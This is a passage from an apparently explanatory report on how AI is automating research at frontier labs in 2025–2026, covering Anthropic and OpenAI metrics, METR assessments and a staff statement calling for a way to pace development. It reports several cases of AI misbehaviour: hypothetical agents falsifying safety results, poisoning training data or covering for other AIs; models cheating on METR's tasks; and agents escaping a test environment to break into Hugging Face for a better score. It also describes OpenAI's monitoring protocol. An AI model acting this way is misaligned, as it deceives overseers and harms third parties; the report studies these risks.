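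The consequences of crossing the threshold also became less definite. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic now commits at this point to pursue the relevant goals on a public list of safety plans. The April update added that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks it should, but did not commit it to doing so.

### Sixteen members of staff

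Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how hard the thresholds had become to apply. The company argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, assessed the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

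Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

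One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) first objected in its review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a "no", then removed the objection in an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest probability anyone could select was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%. The survey's wording may also have pushed people towards low estimates, since it introduced the key question by asking about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, although METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately. In its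 own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but METR's most important criticism was that AI could speed up progress enormously without it. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only chose the direction of research. This criticism would apply even to a perfect survey.

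METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a whole field of research. But there would be no evidence from public use for a new model that a company keeps for its own researchers, which is the case that matters most here.

The review was also a trial of outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material and removed nothing from the review, but it had the right to veto publication. Anthropic later authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, to request outside reviews. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request one for the next risk report, in August 2026.

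### What 25 researchers feared

Field and colleagues held their interviews in August and September 2025, shortly before OpenAI announced its dates. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were in academia. The other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen interviews included some version of the argument that it would make every other AI risk worse by bringing every dangerous ability sooner. In 17, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand, regulate or control it. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

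Most participants broadly expected AI to speed up programming first, then take over pieces of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. A professor expected that people would then become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". One lab researcher suggested watching METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. He thought it might need another five doublings to reach 40 hours. At his assumed rate of one doubling every four months, that would happen around spring 2027.

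According to the study's abstract, 17 of 25 participants also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the strongest coding and research systems for internal use. The detailed results show less agreement. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer about whether labs would release models capable of AI research, ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did.

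The most common reason to expect secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to give its rivals a tool for catching up. In ten, participants said a lab has limited computing power and can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own research at the same time. One former lab employee guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. But labs also need revenue and investors, which gives them a reason to release their models, and a startup founder noted that holding a model back is expensive. Some participants thought leaks and staff who change jobs would spread the methods anyway, and one lab researcher predicted the FBI would raid a company that tried to keep such a system to itself.

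Secrecy worried people partly because outsiders would have less information, and partly because of how a company could use its lead. If the first lab to automate its research improves faster than anyone else, its rivals may never catch up. One former lab researcher feared that the winner would gain permanent control over how AI develops. The abstract lists the concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but in the detailed count it came up in only six interviews, far less often than the fear that society would be unable to adapt in time.

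The clearest division was between the labs and the universities. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path from current methods to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the lab staff said that colleagues regularly discussed the subject at work and that managers encouraged it. One PhD student said that anyone in academia who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

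The lab staff had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong and could see new systems before anyone else. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a lab, and labs have a financial reason to exaggerate. The division therefore doesn't show which side is right. Not all lab staff expected an explosion, and one thought the change would be gradual and visible, and was already happening.

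In 16 interviews, participants named something that could hold automation back, most often limited computing power. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad.

Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI system crossed them. A forecasting researcher explained that the more precisely someone defines a limit, the less it matches the danger it is supposed to prevent. The labs' own thresholds have the same problem. Many participants preferred rules requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research and what they were using internally.

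The sample can't support claims about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They looked for people who disagreed, but people who dismiss the subject are less likely to accept an hour-long interview about it, and 157 of those invited did not take part. A single author created the categories for sorting the answers, and Claude did some of the sorting, so small differences between the counts mean little. The study is most useful as a record of why informed people were worried before AI wrote most of the labs' code.

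### Two dangers

Interviewees often treated two fears as one: that people would no longer understand how AI was being built, and that it would improve too fast. Clymer and colleagues had separated them in April 2025. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors included researchers from American safety organisations and from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. They wanted to add detail to a 2024 statement in which scientists from several countries called for a ban on AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. The statement had not defined meaningful approval.

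The first danger is that people may stop noticing accidents, misuse or bad aims if agents do most of the work. An agent with bad aims could falsify the results of a safety experiment, alter training data to give the next model harmful goals, or fail to report bad behaviour by another AI it is supposed to check. It could also use the lab's computers for unapproved projects. A dishonest employee could direct agents to do any of these things.

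The second danger is that AI may advance too quickly for governments and safety researchers to respond to one new ability before a more dangerous one arrives. Theft also becomes more serious, because a stolen model that can improve itself will keep getting more dangerous.

The first danger doesn't depend on faster progress, as Pistillo and colleagues later argued. The second could also arise without the first, if people understood every step of a lab's research but the results came too quickly for anyone outside the lab to prepare. Theorists from Good to Davidson had mostly asked how fast AI would improve, so the first danger had received much less attention.

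Clymer and colleagues gave each danger its own threshold. A lab crosses the first threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. They argued that before that point, a lab should make sure that its staff thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and that it can detect agents misusing its computers.

The second threshold is much higher. AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before this point, labs should be ready to tell their governments promptly about new dangers and to protect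 their models from the most capable thieves. The authors called rapid self-improvement speculative and said AI might never cross this threshold. They were more confident about the first threshold, and warned that most of the precautions would take over two years to prepare.

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University hosted a closed workshop that supported the same division. The participants came from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues, who wrote up the results, report that participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for. Participants expected competition to push labs to automate as quickly as they could, even if the labs disliked the consequences.

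Much of the disagreement came from different pictures of how research works. In two of them, which resemble Yudkowsky's explosion and fizzle, AI steadily takes over the work. Other participants expected bottlenecks, as Chollet had. For example, if writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. In the last picture, progress may be very rapid but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

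Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not settle the matter in advance. If AI systems learn to do another tenth of the tasks in a lab, people who expect an explosion will see a step towards automating the rest, while people who expect a plateau will say these were the easy tasks. Either side can also dismiss contrary results as temporary. The participants also disagreed about whether an AI that is excellent at AI research would be good at much else. If it needed new data and slow real-world experiments to learn each new field, governments might have time to act after the labs are automated but before the first large effects outside them.

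They did agree that better information would help, and proposed tracking how labs divide their spending between staff and computing power, how large a task they give AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. In 2025 outsiders depended almost entirely on what the companies chose to publish. New transparency rules in California and the European Union changed this little because they did not focus on research automation.

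## 2026: what the labs' own records show

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published far more about how AI was changing their own research than they had the year before. Most of the figures come from company records of code, agent use and staff opinion, and the companies chose what to count. Outsiders could check only part of what was published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

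The records cover the six phases of the work unevenly, with plenty on building and running but very little on deciding what to do.

### Build: counting code

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% by May 2026. By November it wrote more than 90%. The May figure is probably too low, because Anthropic's system for tracing who wrote a line misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated.

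A company could reach 80% without producing more code, so the amount of code matters too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. This timing makes AI the likely cause. The eightfold figure is approximate because elsewhere in the essay Anthropic compares the same output with the whole period from 2021 to 2025.

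Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much of the gain could be real. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, then applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with the rest of research. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about conciseness. If agents use twice as many lines as a person for the same job, an eightfold rise in code means only a fourfold rise in software.

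Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about quality either. Many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026. The company also examined the bugs behind past incidents on its public chat site and found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. Very good engineers wrote that code, so the reviewer is a useful second check. But it now mostly reviews code that Claude wrote, and it may miss the same mistakes that Claude missed.

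Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to it for that long, so it gained a more reliable service rather than four years of extra research time.

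Scores on public programming tests have risen just as steeply. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. In two years models went from solving a few percent of the problems to solving nearly all that can be solved. However, Chan and colleagues warn that success on such tests may not make anyone more productive. They cite a study by Whitfill and colleagues with the title *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR is a proposed change to a codebase.)

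### What staff think they gain

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with its new model, Mythos Preview, compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra work they would have skipped without AI.

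This was a large change from August 2025, when 132 Anthropic staff surveyed by the company reported a 50% gain in productivity. Most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. If both figures for productivity are taken at face value, the multiplier rose from 1.5 to 4 in seven months.

Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than people reported, partly because many of them may not have thought hard about the question. METR's 2025 trial had already shown that programmers' own estimates can be far off. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%.

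People can also mean different things by "productive". In a larger survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value to the person's team or managers. An engineer who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten is working ten times faster, but the team gains little if it barely needed one. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 27% of the work that Claude assisted consisted of tasks that nobody would have done without AI.

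Even a correct multiplier for individuals doesn't show how much faster the whole company advances. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly a 40-fold gain in individual productivity, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that progress would double if staff did their work about five times as fast. If Redwood is right, a true fourfold gain would be enormously important, which is also a reason to doubt that the gain was really fourfold.

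### Run: agents at work

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. That is 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

The figure is a good measure of how much researchers use agents, but it doesn't reliably show what they get from them, so it is not equivalent to three extra days of research. An hour that an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as an hour it spends on a discovery. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast, the same work would add up to half as many agent-workdays.

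Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the hours of interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. This ratio looks higher than OpenAI's, but the two can't be used to tell which lab has automated more, because Anthropic's covers the whole company, including sales and legal staff, while OpenAI's covers its research organisation.

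According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI output a day at public prices in mid-August. That is about $150,000 over a working year, comparable to another employee's salary. One researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays much less than the public price, and it counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who build infrastructure.

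In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The company's compute had grown a lot over that period, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and the company doesn't think they are asking people in another channel instead. Attendance also fell at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is a smaller piece of evidence, but it is more convincing than an opinion poll because people have little reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless they are getting it elsewhere.

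Both labs have tried to measure whether agents succeed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

At Anthropic, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the agent, so many of OpenAI's successes would have been failures by Anthropic's standard. Another Claude judges the sessions and could count too many as successes. The rate could also rise simply because staff learn which tasks to give an agent.

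Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI relied on its own metrics when it claimed in September to have an automated research intern. The company's definition allows for human direction, so a system can qualify even if it often needs correcting, as the intervention figures suggest this one does.

### Design and analyze: experiments with a score

Agents do best when someone else has set a goal and a computer can score the result. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code for training a small AI system run as fast as possible. The rewritten code must still pass the same correctness checks. The model edits the code, times it and tries again, which is a small version of an experimental research loop.

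In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, though someone with a month would presumably get further.

The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code for large training runs. Google's AlphaEvolve, working on code of that kind, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Anthropic says that comparing models on the same starting code is more informative than the size of the speed-up, and that comparison shows a very large improvement in under a year.

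In a harder test, the April 2026 project, Claude agents investigated a research question with no known answer and designed every experiment themselves. They had to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people, whom the weaker model stands in for, may have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

The scoring used two reference points. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method recovered:

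**share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)**

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, those results would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings, and used about $18,000 of compute.

However, the agents worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 between them. The project is therefore poor evidence that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour, but better evidence that a lab can buy a lot of research quickly, at about $22 an hour, when it has a clear way to score the answer.

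The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is a serious weakness, because a supervision method is useful for safety only if it works on the most capable models. Hundreds of hours of trial and error against a single score may favour methods that suit the particular small models tested.

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, Lu and colleagues describe a pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main programme. Chan and colleagues, who include Jeff Clune, one of the pipeline's creators, call it an early proof of concept. The accepted paper shows that AI can carry out every step from idea to finished paper, but not how often the pipeline produces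 something worth reading or whether any lab would use the finding.

AI also contributes to design in ordinary work at the labs, but the evidence for this is vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". That description could cover anything from a quick question to a complete experimental plan.

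### Communicate: too much to read

Agents write reports far faster than people can read them. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In response, staff have built tools that show what the agents are doing, and they spend more time monitoring chains of agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work" and identify human attention as the bottleneck on what agents can produce.

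AI will probably do some of this new work too, since an agent can summarise what other agents have done. That saves time but leaves people dependent on the summary. One Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### A single figure for the whole job

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research and development AI was doing. The company released it while arguing that labs should be able to slow down together in a way that others can verify. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, AI completed 1% of this work with only high-level human supervision in March and 26% in August.

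The 26% is the share of work that Anthropic placed at level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Chan and colleagues call this work "autonomously completed", which is a little too strong because a level-4 task can still need human correction.

The rise is steep partly because the figure counts only tasks that reach a threshold. Suppose a lab has 100 equal tasks and AI does a large part of each, but only one has reached level 4. If a better model does slightly more of every task, another 25 might reach level 4. The lab's figure would then jump from 1% to 26%, even though the total amount of work AI does had risen only modestly. Anthropic's figure therefore shows that within five months many tasks reached the point where a person mostly supervises, not that AI was doing 26 times as much work.

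Someone also has to decide which level a task has reached and how much it counts towards the total. Monitoring a training run takes many hours, while deciding to start the run might take one meeting. Weighting tasks by hours would give that decision almost no weight.

AI's share of the work also does not translate directly into speed. METR estimated in its October assessment that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

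### Longer tasks, and a test near its limit

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that doesn't depend on a lab's internal records. METR finds out how long a skilled person takes to do each of 228 tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI system attempt them and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The usual horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and a stricter one uses 80%. A horizon of 12 hours refers to tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though the AI may finish them much faster.

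In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives these values for more recent models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
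| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, compared with about every seven months before that. If this rate has continued since Mythos Preview, the best models of December 2026 would have a horizon of around 60 hours. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

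The 80% horizon is more useful to a lab that wants an agent to work unsupervised, and it's four to ten times shorter. Long tasks are difficult partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty in a row only 36% of the time, unless it notices and fixes its mistakes. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between them isn't closing.

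By late 2026 the test had almost stopped working for the most capable models. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, which is why the range for Mythos Preview is so wide. Cheating is an even bigger problem. METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% illegitimate.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for it. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. As of October, its data file had no horizons for any newer frontier model.

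METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. A month of real research usually involves other people, changing goals and results that are hard to interpret. The trend is strong evidence that agents can complete longer tasks, but much weaker evidence that they could run a research programme.

### Decide: research taste

AI contributes least to choosing research directions. OpenAI sorted what its agents wrote by phase of research and found that every kind of activity increased between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring, but planning was still a tiny share. This measure understates planning, though, because an agent might need thousands of lines to build an experiment and only a sentence to cancel it.

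Anthropic tested judgement more directly. It searched records of researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher took a wrong turn, such as chasing a false explanation for a training run that kept crashing. It then showed various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

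Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments at which the researcher chose badly, so these results don't show that the models had better judgement than the researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

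How often the model would have the better suggestion in ordinary work depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they went wrong in one decision out of four, a model with these two win rates would have the better suggestion about 31% of the time. That could still be very helpful to a researcher who knew when to take the advice. But the judge in the test knew how the session had ended, while a researcher has to choose before knowing the outcome. Telling good suggestions from bad ones in advance is a large part of what researchers mean by taste.

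The decisions in the test were also small. Picking the next step in an investigation is much easier than deciding whether the investigation is worth doing or whether to use months of compute on an idea. The experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better came closer to these larger decisions, but people had supplied the ideas and the standard tests for comparing them.

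Anthropic doubts that this limitation will hold progress back for long. It argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this kind of work. If setting directions takes less than a tenth of the effort and AI does the rest, each researcher can steer many more projects. Models might also acquire taste later, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

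The argument about incremental progress is only partly persuasive, because someone still has to choose which of the many small improvements to scale up. When experiments are easy to run, they produce more candidates, which makes that choice harder. Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Compute is also limited, so a lab with a thousand agents and poor judgement could waste most of it.

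Taste may also be slower to train than coding. Developers can test a program within minutes, but it can take months to learn whether a decision about research direction was right, and nobody finds out what a different choice would have produced. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and labs have few of these for large decisions. But their records of past experiments are growing quickly, and the rise from 51% to 64% in five months suggests that models are getting better at smaller judgements, at least.

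Anthropic's hiring has already changed to match. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical recruitment, and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise and implementation. Researchers have usually developed their judgement through years of the kind of junior work that agents now do. A lab that hires fewer beginners may therefore later have fewer people who can tell whether its agents are heading in the right direction.

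## July to December 2026: lab staff ask for a way to slow down

In its June essay on how much of its code Claude writes, Anthropic also argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that institutions and alignment research could catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the first explicit call by a frontier lab for a globally coordinated way to pause. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the essay, told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. Within eight weeks, more than a thousand employees of competing labs had signed a similar request.

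### A pause that others could verify

Anthropic says a pause would be useful only if several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Each lab would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides whether either has happened.

The essay's model is arms control, particularly the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. But a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it needs have many innocent uses. A lab that secretly continued while others slowed down could take the lead. Inspection systems for other technologies took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much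 time.

A single lab could pause on its own tomorrow. Anthropic objects that this would only change which lab is in front, and could leave everyone less safe if the new leader was less careful. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but nobody has built the tools needed to verify this.

The argument is sound but limited, and a lab that would rather not stop can use it as an excuse. A lab can do useful things alone. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that every lab would benefit from moving more resources into alignment, even if its competitors didn't and its own progress slowed a little.

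### The July incident and the first pause

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI then paused some of its own training. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. One reason was the incident, and another was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

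OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements.

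Anthropic did not immediately follow. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 9 September, Fortune (2026) was reporting that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents, and were also working on more powerful models.

### What the signatories asked for

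*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It is a statement of about 150 words, signed by employees of frontier AI companies. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

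The argument has five premises:

1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. It is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems.
3. Society may therefore need the option to buy time, so that it can deal with new risks and improve security and oversight.
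4. Competition discourages every company and every country from slowing down alone.
5. The tools for setting the pace of the whole frontier don't exist yet.

The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The first premise is about what the companies believe, which their employees are well placed to know. Claiming that the companies are right would be harder to defend. The second premise requires only a real risk of an intelligence explosion, so people who think one is unlikely can still accept it. The 2025 Georgetown workshop had reached much the same position.

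In the statement, the signatories don't ask any lab to slow down now or specify what would justify doing so later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party to support them, but did not want a pause. Mowshowitz thinks the word "pace" attracted people who would not have signed a call for a "pause".

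The request also mentions existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. Over the previous two months the US government had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of another. But controls on release don't cover internal deployment. When he signed, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wrote that if the rules cover only public models, the most advanced capabilities could move into private systems that outsiders can't examine.

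### Who signed, and how far they agree

The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later. The total then passed 1,290, as Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported, and the programmer Simon Willison put it at 1,324 in early August.

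The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

Support was uneven across the companies. In a copy of the launch-day list saved by akrolsmir (2026), 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By a rough count that evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These percentages are hard to interpret because the staff totals include recruiters and salespeople, and someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about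 their job, or not heard about it on the first day.

Seventy people added public comments at launch, and their views varied widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, but thinks automated research could make it so within a couple of years. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that an attempt to set the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, worried that many proposals for a pause would give a few people control of AI.

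In his comment, Alex Cloud of Anthropic said that a year earlier he wrote his own code, and that he now gives Claude high-level instructions to test his ideas. He expects this to continue, perhaps until AI development is dramatically faster and involves almost no human input, and he doesn't think the world is ready. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had in 2013.

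### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Axios compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race, and each rates the possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The numbers are invented.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
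| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. The people running a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have a reason to keep racing.

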